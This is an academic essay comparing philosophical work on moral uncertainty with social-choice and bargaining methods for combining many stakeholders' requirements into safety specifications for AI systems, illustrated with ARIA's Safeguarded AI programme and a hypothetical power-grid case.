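# Bargaining among moral theories and bargaining among stakeholders: what work on moral uncertainty implies for aggregating people's requirements for AI systems

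## Two problems with the same form: one person unsure about morality, many people who disagree

Moral uncertainty is the condition of someone who has to act without knowing which moral theory is true. Philosophers who study it look for a rule that combines the verdicts of several theories, and the person's confidence in each, into one decision. Economists and political theorists study a problem of the same form, called social choice, in which several people rank the options differently and the group has to reach a decision. Researchers in AI safety have recently encountered this collective problem. An engineer who wants to prove that an AI system is safe first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system may and may not do, and the people whom the system affects want different things from it. A designer of AI systems can borrow from the philosophers only as far as a moral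 theory that one person is considering resembles a person with a stake in the outcome, and how far that is differs from one part of the rule to another.

### One person, several theories

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) opens with the case of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows this, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether buying the meal is permissible. Catholic theologians argued over similar questions from the sixteenth century on, but MacAskill and colleagues counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles from modern times that discuss moral uncertainty at length.

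Invented numbers can illustrate Alice's doubt. She thinks either a demanding theory is true, on which the nets matter far more than the dinner, or a lenient one, on which her own evening matters slightly more. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives it of being true, here 30% for the demanding theory and 70% for the lenient one. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. On the demanding theory, the nets have a choiceworthiness of 100 and the dinner 0, while on the lenient theory the dinner has 10 and the nets 0.

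Some theories only rank the options, so their numbers show only which options are better or worse. Other theories also fix how large one difference in choiceworthiness is compared with another. Philosophers say that such a theory has an interval scale, and the usual comparison is with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Similarly, multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, gives another description of the same theory.

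The rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness" (MEC) multiplies each theory's number by the credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(option) = p₁ × CW₁(option) + p₂ × CW₂(option) + …

The nets score 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 and the meal scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so Alice buys the nets. MEC treats doubt about morality the same way expected utility theory treats doubt about the weather, and MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of it as their default. Under the rival rule, "my favourite theory", Alice acts on the theory she finds most probable, which is the lenient one, so she goes to dinner.

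The standard objection to MEC is that its sum is meaningful only if the two theories' scales use the same unit. An interval scale permits dividing the demanding theory's numbers by 100, and the nets then score 0.3 against the meal's 7. Alice now goes out to eat, although neither theory has changed. Critics also call MEC fanatical, because a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice if its numbers are large enough.

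"My favourite theory" needs no common unit, but *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) repeats two objections to it. First, it ignores the stakes. If a theory with 51% credence slightly prefers an act, that act is chosen even if the theory with 49% rates it as enormously worse. Second, it depends on how one counts theories. If Alice's lenient theory is split into three variants that agree about dinner, each with a little over 23% credence, the demanding theory becomes her favourite at 30%.

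Alice could also decide by tossing a coin. A coin toss is a lottery, meaning an assignment of probabilities to options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each theory values a lottery at its expected choiceworthiness, so a fair coin toss between the nets and the meal is worth 50 on the demanding theory and 5 on the lenient one. They admit that some moral theories do not fit this assumption, and that they don't know how to do without it. The Pareto frontier consists of the options and lotteries for which no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another. The nets, the meal and every coin toss between them, fair or weighted, lie on the frontier. Burning the £20 note does not, because the fair coin toss is better on both theories.

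### From theories to people

The comparison with group decisions arose from the difficulty of adding up value across moral theories. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) imagined an act that raises total happiness by 5 units and lowers average happiness by 2. Someone unsure whether total or average utilitarianism is right has no obvious way to weigh the 5 against the 2. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. He called this a metaphor and said he did not think it was exactly right.

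MacAskill made the comparison systematic in a 2016 article on normative uncertainty as a voting problem, which became the chapter on the "social choice analogy" in MacAskill and colleagues' book. He treats both problems as a search for the best compromise, whether among people with competing preferences or among theories with competing recommendations. Alice's theories become voters, and her credences determine how many votes each gets. This suits theories that only rank options, but when a theory also specifies how much better one option is than another, voting ignores that information. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore turned to bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies which of several mutually beneficial deals the parties should strike. They treat one mind as a group because the agent's parts conflict but can act only as a whole. They tested the Nash bargaining solution,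 which picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

A case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) comes close to turning a conflict between moral theories into one between people. The paper starts from a common practice among philanthropists, who split their money across causes in proportion to their credence in the moral views behind them. It then applies this practice to a flooding mine, where ten giraffes are stuck in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the others, blocking neither saves some of each, and blocking both halfway kills them all. The person with the bricks is torn between Peter Singer's view, on which all creatures with moral standing count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts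 for less than a giraffe. Singer's view favours saving the canaries, and Kagan's favours saving the giraffes. Splitting the bricks in proportion to credence would be the worst choice on either view.

Kaczmarek and colleagues ask what Singer and Kagan would do if they were there in person. Each would see that he could not determine the outcome alone, and would adjust to the other. So Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a representative and treat moral uncertainty as a problem of cooperation.

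Laid side by side, the two problems match up as follows.

| | One person unsure about morality | Many people who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Party | a moral theory | a stakeholder: a person or group |
| Weight | credence in the theory | the stakeholder's share of the say |
| Scale | choiceworthiness | utility |
| Options | acts open to the person | specifications open to the designers |
| Who acts | the person | whoever builds or runs the AI system |

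Some rows match better than others. Credence is the probability that a theory is true, and at most one of several rival theories is true. A stakeholder's weight is not a probability, since a city's residents are no less entitled to safe electricity because a company's wishes are also reasonable. Stakeholders can also misreport their preferences or leave the negotiation, which theories cannot do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories "bargaining" is only metaphorical, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree. When a city and a company fail to agree, there are actual consequences.

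### One specification for many people

Developers of AI systems already have to deal with human disagreement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fine-tunes a model on people's preferences between its outputs, and constitutional AI uses a list of high-level principles, but the people who supply the preferences or principles may disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that developers should use social choice theory to handle such disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the same direction for research. It describes disagreement over how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", and adds that institutions such as voting manage disagreement in ways people accept. Managing disagreement in this way is a more modest aim than Alice's, since she hopes to act according to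 a moral truth she has not yet identified.

The need for one answer is most acute in the designs that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls guaranteed safe AI. These have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a formal proof or, failing that, an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues want this because tests alone can miss failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

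A verifier needs a written specification to check a system against. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that never acts in a way that may plausibly cause harm to a human, and point out that this requirement needs formal definitions of both "harm" and "cause". Their definition of a guaranteed safe system also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. Many people's opinions about risk therefore have to be combined into a single mathematical object. The definition also allows a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, and such a distribution looks much like Alice's credences. But somebody must still decide whether the system has to meet every specification in the set, or how much probability each one gets.

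The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's employer at the time, committed £59 million to a programme along these lines. Its goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that monitors other AI agents and keeps their behaviour safe using a world model and specifications. In October 2024 a call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams of social scientists, lawyers and others for up to 18 months. Among the open problems it listed were "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had tried the same tool on moral theories five years earlier.

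### The ASPAI project

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams, including "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" (ASPAI), led by the computer scientist Markus Brill. The team set out to build a framework that elicits different stakeholders' risk thresholds and safety conditions and combines them into something a gatekeeper could use. ARIA planned to notify applicants in February 2025, so even an 18-month project should be finished or nearly finished by autumn 2026.

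In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options a society should consent to, given what each of its members finds acceptable. One of their opening examples is the operators of autonomous energy grids deciding which actions the system may take without human approval. In their model, each voter reports a utility for every option and a cut-off below which she does not consent. A rule turns these reports into a set of permitted options, which may be empty or include every option, and somebody else later picks from the set. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues thank ARIA for funding under this project.

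Dong and colleagues give three reasons to eliminate an option: too few voters consent to it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a decisively better option is available, such as one that everyone consents to when somebody objects to the first. The protection for minorities adapts a voting rule by Hervé Moulin. A group making up a share s/n of the voters can block an option if none of its members consents to it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the options to it. Ten voters in a hundred can thus block any option that they all rank in their bottom tenth and none of them consents to, however the other ninety vote.

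Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. The minority veto alone let through options that fewer than half the voters approved, in 52 of 319 votes on chatbot answers to ethical questions and in all 60 cases about who should get a kidney. A majority threshold alone let through options that some group was entitled to block, in 50 of the 319 chatbot votes and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. They prefer a version of the veto that compares the number of objectors with the number of supporters instead of with the total number of voters. Ten objectors in a hundred can then block 10/90 of the options, about 11%, while a group close to half the voters can block nearly anything. This version had neither fault in any of the datasets, as their theorems guarantee.

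The main weakness is the data, which cover chatbot answers, political elections, kidney allocation, self-driving-car dilemmas and synthetic votes. None of the data come from stakeholders deciding what a working system may do. The analysis also assumes that voters report truthfully, an issue Dong and colleagues leave for later work.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), also funded by ARIA and co-written by Paul Goldberg, another member of the team, examines how many questions it takes to find a proposal that every stakeholder accepts. Stakeholders answer only yes or no to each proposal. Proposals can be lotteries, which for an AI system can mean sending 90% of the traffic to a strong but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. In one example, none of three options is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%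 is. The paper's procedures either find such a mixture or prove that none exists, in which case the designers should change the options instead of continuing to search. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so consulting a whole city would take a great many.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) also treats society's control over AI as a social choice problem. Niclas Boehmer is also on the ASPAI team. The results are still preliminary for use in a gatekeeper. Dong and colleagues and Choo and colleagues give precise rules and prove results about them, but they don't provide a specification that a verifier could check. They also work with limits that stakeholders set, whereas ARIA's call had asked for bargains that stakeholders might reach as well.

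### A power grid with two stakeholders

In a hypothetical case that combines these elements, a city is considering letting an AI system run its power grid. The residents and the company that operates the grid have equal weight, and they are considering three specifications for the system. The numbers are utilities on a scale that, for now, the two parties are assumed to share.

| Specification | What it allows | Residents | Operator |
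|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | humans approve every action | 10 | 0 |
| Free | the system acts alone | 0 | 10 |
| Bounded | the system acts alone within tested limits | 8 | 8 |
| (no deployment) | the grid stays as it is | 7 | 0 |

Residents like Strict best because they get better forecasts and keep human control. The operator gains nothing from it because it has to pay people to approve each action. If the city does not deploy the system, residents keep a grid that serves them adequately and the operator gets no savings.

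The table could equally describe one official who divides her credence evenly between two moral theories, one that puts human control first and one that puts cheap and plentiful power first. The rule that adds up weighted numbers gives the same totals for her as for the city: Strict 5, Free 5, Bounded 8 and no deployment 3.5. It therefore selects Bounded. "My favourite theory" doesn't select an option when the weights are equal. If one percentage point of weight shifts to the residents' side, it selects Strict, which leaves the operator with nothing.

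The consent rule of Dong and colleagues needs a cut-off for what each party will accept, as well as utilities. Suppose the residents accept anything that gives them at least the 7 they have now, and the operator accepts anything above 0. Strict and Free then each have the consent of one of the two parties, enough to pass a threshold of one half. The minority veto removes both, because each party makes up half the electorate and prefers two of the three specifications, more than half of them, to the one it rejects. Bounded remains because nobody objects to it.

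Lotteries add options. For instance, the grid could run under one specification on some days and another on the rest. An even mixture of Strict and Bounded is worth 9 to the residents and 4 to the operator, and an even mixture of Bounded and Free reverses these values. Both mixtures lie on the Pareto frontier, which runs from Strict through Bounded to Free. An even mixture of Strict and Free is worth only 5 to each party. That is 3 less than each gets from Bounded, and it leaves the residents 2 worse off than if the city had never deployed the system.

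## Whose views count, and with what weight

Alice's weights are credences, so a good argument should change them. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone who has 50% credence in each of two theories and hears that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but doesn't yet know which. After reading the paper, she will have, say, 60% credence in the theory it supports and 40% in the other.

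The residents' half share in the decision about the power grid represents their claim to a say, so arguments about energy policy don't change it. A persuasive essay on cheap power may change what some residents want, and therefore their utilities in the table, but it is no reason to cut their share from a half to a third. Such a reason would have to concern their standing, for example that the AI system will control only an industrial district where few of them live.

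People who lose a vote can also complain that the winners wronged them. If Alice sets a theory aside, she may be making a moral mistake, but she does not wrong the theory. This difference affects which tie-breaking rules are acceptable. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the case of John, who divides his credence evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may act on either, he can sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014 that John may not act on whichever of the tied theories he violated last, so once he has followed one view, he sticks with it. In a city with two equal groups, the same rule would make the group that lost the first decision lose all the later ones, and its members would reasonably ask for a turn.

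### Does it matter what the numbers mean?

Alice's weights are probabilities, so MEC's weighted sum is an expectation, and she can defend maximising it in the way people defend expected utility theory. But if 60% of a city's population holds a moral view, that doesn't make the view 60% likely to be true, so a sum that uses the 60% as a weight isn't an expectation. Only a principle of fairness could justify using that sum, and a theory of what one uncertain person should do doesn't need such a principle. One could conclude that designers of AI systems have nothing to learn from theories of moral uncertainty.

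The reply is that the rules need only non-negative numbers that sum to one, so whatever follows from the numbers holds for both theories and people. Some AI researchers already work on this basis. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats the share of a population that endorses an ethical theory as the credence in that theory, and lists several earlier papers that use moral uncertainty to combine the values of social groups.

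A result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) lends the reply some support. If a machine acts for two parties and may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. A policy here is a complete plan for what the machine does after each possible series of observations. The weights identify a point on the Pareto frontier and are neither probabilities nor entitlements. The parties could arrive at them by bargaining.

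The reply works for claims about what a rule will select, but not for claims about which rule to adopt or how to set the weights, since those depend on what the weights are for. Gustafsson's main argument carries over. He uses the new paper to attack "my favourite theory", a rule he had defended in 2014. Suppose that, whichever theory the paper supports, the reader will face a choice between a bold act and a moderate one. The bold act is worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the moderate act is worth 4 on both. A reader who follows her favourite theory always acts boldly. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so on that theory her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the moderate act is worth 4. The same holds if the second theory is true, so she knows in advance that her plan is worse on either theory.

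Two political parties could face the same choice, with an election that each is equally likely to win in place of the paper. If the winner acts boldly, each party expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the moderate act. The figure is 3 instead of 3.4 because a good argument is more likely to favour a true theory than a false one, and an election has no such tendency.

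In the power-grid example, the exact weights don't affect the choice as long as each side has more than a fifth of the total. On the shared scale, Bounded scores 8 whatever the weights are, while Strict scores 10 times the residents' share and Free scores 10 times the operator's. A weighted sum therefore selects Bounded throughout that range. Without Bounded, it would select Strict if the residents had more than half the weight and Free if the operator did, so a small shift near an even split could change the choice.

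### Splitting a theory and splitting a company

Splitting Alice's lenient theory into three variants changed the verdict of "my favourite theory", although the variants agreed about dinner. Rules that use all the credences avoid this problem. The variants' probabilities add up to the 0.7 that the undivided theory had, so MEC gives them the same total weight. The weighted Nash rule raises each party's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. Multiplying powers of the same gain adds their exponents, so the three variants together contribute that gain to the power 0.7, as the undivided theory did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. It holds exactly when the copies agree about every option. Versions that disagree about some options can, and should be able to, change the result.

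Gustafsson and Torpman tried to rescue "my favourite theory" by counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread thinly over many versions that differ in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism, in which she has only a little credence, then becomes her favourite theory, so she has to choose an unequal distribution that every version of prioritarianism rejects.

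Gustafsson answers that the objection rests on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most probably right, but that rule can lead her through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, but then there must be a principle for grouping theories, which the defender of "my favourite theory" can adopt too. He adds that prioritarianism has many versions because it contains an arbitrary element, and that arbitrariness may be a fair reason to give a theory less weight. This reply helps only someone already committed to following a single theory. MEC and the weighted Nash rule give Tracy a sensible answer without any grouping.

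The laws of probability do not stop a stakeholder group from gaining weight by splitting in two. Suppose that a city gives each group with a stake in the grid one seat and that only Strict and Free are on offer. The city draws a seat by lot and lets its holder choose, so Free has a probability of 1/2. The operator then splits into a generating company and a network company, both of which want Free. Supporters of Free now hold two of the three seats, so its probability rises to 2/3. The residents' expected utility falls from 5 to 3.3, although nobody's interests have changed.

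The weighted Nash rule doesn't stop a party from gaining influence by splitting if weights are assigned by seat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two opposed options and each party's worst option as its fallback, the Nash solution is the lottery in which each party chooses with probability equal to its weight. Splitting a party leaves this lottery unchanged only if the party's weight is divided among its parts. This happens automatically with credence in a moral theory, but not with seats.

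A good compromise option limits the damage the operator can do by adding seats. If Bounded is available and the city maximises the weighted sum, Free wins only when the operator's companies have more than four fifths of the seats. Since the residents have one seat, the operator would need five companies.

The city could also follow Gustafsson and Torpman's principle and merge any parties that are certain never to want different things. This would merge the two companies, unless they faked a disagreement about something trivial, but it would also merge a million like-minded residents into a single party. Merging moral theories is harmless because the merged theory gets the sum of their credences, so the city would need to add up the parties' weights in the same way. It could fix the operating side's total weight before anyone reorganises and make any new companies share it, but someone would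 still have to decide which parties belong to the same side.

### Parties who disagree about the facts

Alice's two theories differ on how much the children's lives matter, but not on how many children the bed nets protect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt build this agreement about facts into their model by having every theory evaluate uncertain outcomes with the agent's own probabilities. Stakeholders, however, often disagree about facts as well as values. Critch's main theorem shows that when two parties disagree about facts, fixed weights can leave both worse off.

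His example is a robot that divides a cake for its two owners. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The first owner is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each owner gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to the first owner when it looks red and to the second when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs.

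A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If neither owner has more than two thirds of the weight, halving the cake maximises the sum. If one has more, that owner gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Critch's theorem states what a Pareto-optimal machine must do instead. After an observation o, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

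Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(o) is the probability the first party assigned to the observation, given what the machine had done. E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility the first party expects after the observation, according to its own beliefs. The machine uses each party's beliefs to judge that party's interests, and shifts weight towards the party that predicted the observation better. If the cake looks red and the starting weights were equal, giving it to the first owner scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores 10.

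When the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights don't shift. The result is a sum with fixed weights, which the economist John Harsanyi recommended for combining people's utilities. Alice's theories are all evaluated with the same beliefs, so the literature on moral uncertainty could keep the weights fixed when new facts came in. Designers who apply its formulas to stakeholders are also assuming that the stakeholders have the same beliefs.

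The theorem has an uncomfortable consequence for the power grid. Suppose the residents are 90% sure that a severe storm will hit the region this winter, the operator is 90% sure that none will, and the utilities in the table don't depend on the storm. Starting from equal weights, Critch's formula selects Strict if the storm comes and Free if it doesn't. Each side expects 9, which is better than the 8 it would get from Bounded. But by spring one side has 10 and the other has 0, even though misjudging the weather doesn't weaken the losing side's claim to a say.

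Critch describes the shift as the settling of a bet, and he points out that Pareto optimality requires it whether or not the parties think of it as betting. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which restates the theorem, suggests that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided that the parties uphold the contract after the bets are settled. That is a demanding condition for a public utility, where the losing side can go to court or vote out the city council. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have nothing more to learn from them. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, since a party may gain by exaggerating how much the machine's decisions affect it.

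Critch's proof also lets us interpret the weights in terms of moral uncertainty. He imagines a hidden coin, tossed with probabilities w₁ and w₂, that determines both whose picture of the world is right and whose utility function the machine ought to maximise. A machine that learns about the coin from its observations follows the formula above. Critch calls the coin a fiction because it links facts to values that may be unrelated to them. For one person, though, the link can be real. She may believe that if a religion's historical claims are true, its ethics probably is too. Evidence about history should then change her credence in the ethics and help her towards the truth, whereas in the city the same calculation only settles a bet.

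### Weights that vary from option to option

Szabo and Modgil want weights to change for another reason. Researchers often measure the public's moral views with simplified dilemmas, such as whom a self-driving car should spare, but a machine in a real situation may be able to apply some theories much more reliably than others. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower a theory's credence for an option when the machine has poor grounds for evaluating that option by that theory.

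In their example, FROBO, a small firefighting robot, is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade and can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, rates the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Its rule in favour of saving lives covers the patient, and it rates the left room 4 and the right room 3. Both theories favour the left room.

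The initial credences are 60% for act utilitarianism and 40% for the two-level theory. FROBO has little computing power, so it forecasts consequences badly. Szabo and Modgil multiply a credence by 0.1 wherever the evaluation depends on such a forecast, then rescale the credences for each room so that they sum to one. Both evaluations of the left room depend on forecasts, so its credences remain 60% and 40%. For the right room, only act utilitarianism's evaluation does, so the split becomes about 13% to 87%. The expected choiceworthiness of the left room is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61. Under MEC, FROBO therefore goes to the right room, even though the left room scores higher under both theories.

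This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory rates one option above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate it under both of the adjustment formulas they study. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total, and don't regard it as a defect. In their account of admissions at Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

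The comparison with Berkeley admissions is less convincing than the arithmetic. The Berkeley women applied to different departments, but a theory cannot be 40% likely to be true in one room and 87% likely in the other. The rooms differ in how far FROBO can trust its calculations. With any single pair of credences, the left room scores higher, because both theories rate it one point higher. The reversal also depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's numbers doesn't change the theory on an interval scale, but the left room then scores 8.2 and the right room about 3.9. Such a change doesn't affect the ranking under ordinary MEC, because each theory has the same weight for every option.

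Szabo and Modgil say they don't claim that agents ought to adjust credences by their formulas. Their practical point holds without the formulas, because a machine that forecasts badly shouldn't trust its forecasts. It could correct the forecasts and leave the weights unchanged. Leaving them unchanged matters more when the weights stand for people. If everyone whom FROBO serves prefers that it save the insulin, a weighting formula that sends it to the other room is hard to justify to any of them.

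### Weights that the parties would agree on

So far, someone has had to supply the starting weights from outside. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems instead approximate what the people affected by a decision would agree to. Contractualism is the view that such agreements determine how people with different values should act together. In the version they use, everyone joins the agreement freely and expects it to leave them better off than their best alternative, and nobody deceives or coerces anyone. These conditions keep one party from simply imposing its view on the others.

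Levine and colleagues suggest that the parties might bargain over how much each person's welfare counts and let the system maximise the resulting weighted sum. They suggest equal weights as a default, which designers could adjust to the system's function. They propose measuring how good an agreement is by the product of everyone's gains, the quantity that the Nash rule maximises.

Negotiating every decision would take too much time and effort. The system therefore chooses among methods such as real negotiation, a simulated negotiation between models of the parties, and stored rules. It picks the one with the highest expected product of the parties' gains, after subtracting the time and effort the method takes. If a town bans noise after 10 pm but all the neighbours of a New Year's Eve party have agreed to it, a system that treats the ban as an easy substitute for the neighbours' agreement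 could let the music continue.

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can switch between such methods when prompted to. They wrote 240 cases for AI agents, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did poorly on that half and well on the other. Models told to simulate a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers but produced the most text. Telling models to choose a method before answering gave results in between, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

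The near-perfect scores are little evidence of real agreement. Levine and colleagues labelled the correct answers by the outcome of an ideal bargain, then prompted the models to reason towards that same outcome. Nobody asked a collaborator about the file. A simulated person loses nothing by being outvoted, but the owner of the file could object to what the agent did in her name. Levine and colleagues do say that real negotiation is especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement, and the specification for the power grid is such a case.

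Their proposal leaves open who counts as a party. The product has one factor for each affected agent, all with the same exponent. The Nash lottery between Strict and Free gives Free about one chance in a million if each of a million residents is an agent and the operator is one more, but one chance in two if the residents are one agent. Levine and colleagues also mention AI agents among those whose goals a system will have to take into account. If AI agents count as parties, the operator can gain influence by running more copies of its own agent, without founding new companies.

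## Putting different parties on one scale

Even if the parties agree on weights, their utilities need a common unit before a weighted sum can select an option. The power-grid table is based on the assumption that a unit of utility is worth the same for the residents as for the operator. Suppose instead that one unit of the residents' utility is worth k units of the operator's. With equal weights, and leaving out the shared factor of one half, Bounded scores 8k + 8, Strict scores 10k and Free scores 10. Bounded has the highest score if k is between 1/4 and 4, Free if k is below 1/4, and Strict if k is above 4.

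The parties' preferences don't determine k, because utilities, like choiceworthiness, are on an interval scale. If the residents are indifferent between Bounded and a lottery that yields Strict with probability 0.8 and Free with probability 0.2, then Bounded lies four fifths of the way from Free to Strict, whether Free, Bounded and Strict are assigned 0, 8 and 10 or 0, 80 and 100. With more questions of this kind we could find values for other specifications, but we still couldn't compare the residents' unit with the operator's.

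### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group has to use a weighted sum if it meets some conditions that look mild. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, restate his theorem for a person whose moral theories act as advisers. Each theory must rank lotteries consistently enough to have a utility function, which rules out, for example, preferences that run in a circle. The person's own ranking must be consistent in the same way. And whenever every theory rates one lottery at least as high as another, the person must do so too. Her utility function then has the form

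U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where none of the numbers c₁ to cₙ is negative.

The theorem leaves open how large these numbers are. MEC satisfies it by using the credences, and "my favourite theory" satisfies it by using 1 for the most probable theory and 0 for all the others. If two theories disagree about a pair of options, either option can be favoured, depending on the numbers chosen. The theorem does rule out using one set of numbers for today's decision and another for tomorrow's.

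Each c combines a weight and a unit, and Hänni and Popper point out that the two are interchangeable. Doubling the scale of a party's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight, so one can present any set of c's as MEC with any positive credences by rescaling the theories. If a city negotiated equal weights for the residents and the operator, but an engineer entered the residents' utilities on a scale from 0 to 100 and the operator's on a scale from 0 to 10, k would be 10 and the sum would select Strict. The Nash rule avoids this problem, because multiplying one party's gains by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same factor, but anyone who uses Harsanyi's sum needs some way to choose the unit.

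### Do moral theories share a unit?

Many philosophers think that moral theories have no common unit. The most general argument for this view is the one just given about the residents, which applies to any theory that consists only of a ranking of options and lotteries.

Particular cases support the same conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that Tracy was almost certain of. Both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but if a life saved is used as the common unit, the exchange rate between the theories depends on whose lives are used to set it. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving Betty as well as Annie adds √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian's total and 9 to the utilitarian's,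 so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, it adds √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 and 9, so one prioritarian unit equals between 16 and 17 utilitarian ones.

Sometimes a natural unit exists but makes one theory decisive in nearly every case. Average and total utilitarianism coincide in a world with one inhabitant, so one might equate their units there. The philosopher Brian Hedden calculated that, unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, MEC would then recommend a policy that raises the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If one instead equates the units in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every real decision.

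MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show only that some pairs of theories lack a common unit. Two versions of utilitarianism may differ only in whether they count all sentient creatures or only humans. Both assign the same value to a human life, which gives them an obvious common unit. People also make such comparisons in ordinary talk, as when they say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination. If James and Jane are conscientious, the strength of their preferences reflects the strength of their moral views, and we can compare the preferences.

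That reply relies on comparisons between people, which economists have disputed for much longer. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe the problems of comparing between people and between theories as formally analogous. Yet most of us compare the strength of different people's preferences daily, and anyone who wants to maximise total welfare has to.

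### Equal range and equal variance

A designer who can't discover the unit can still choose one. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that a person in moral doubt should treat the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Dividing by the range achieves this:

equal range: û(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

The rule then picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the û's. It works like range voting, in which each voter gives every candidate a score between fixed limits. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatised the same rule for people in 1999 under the name relative utilitarianism.

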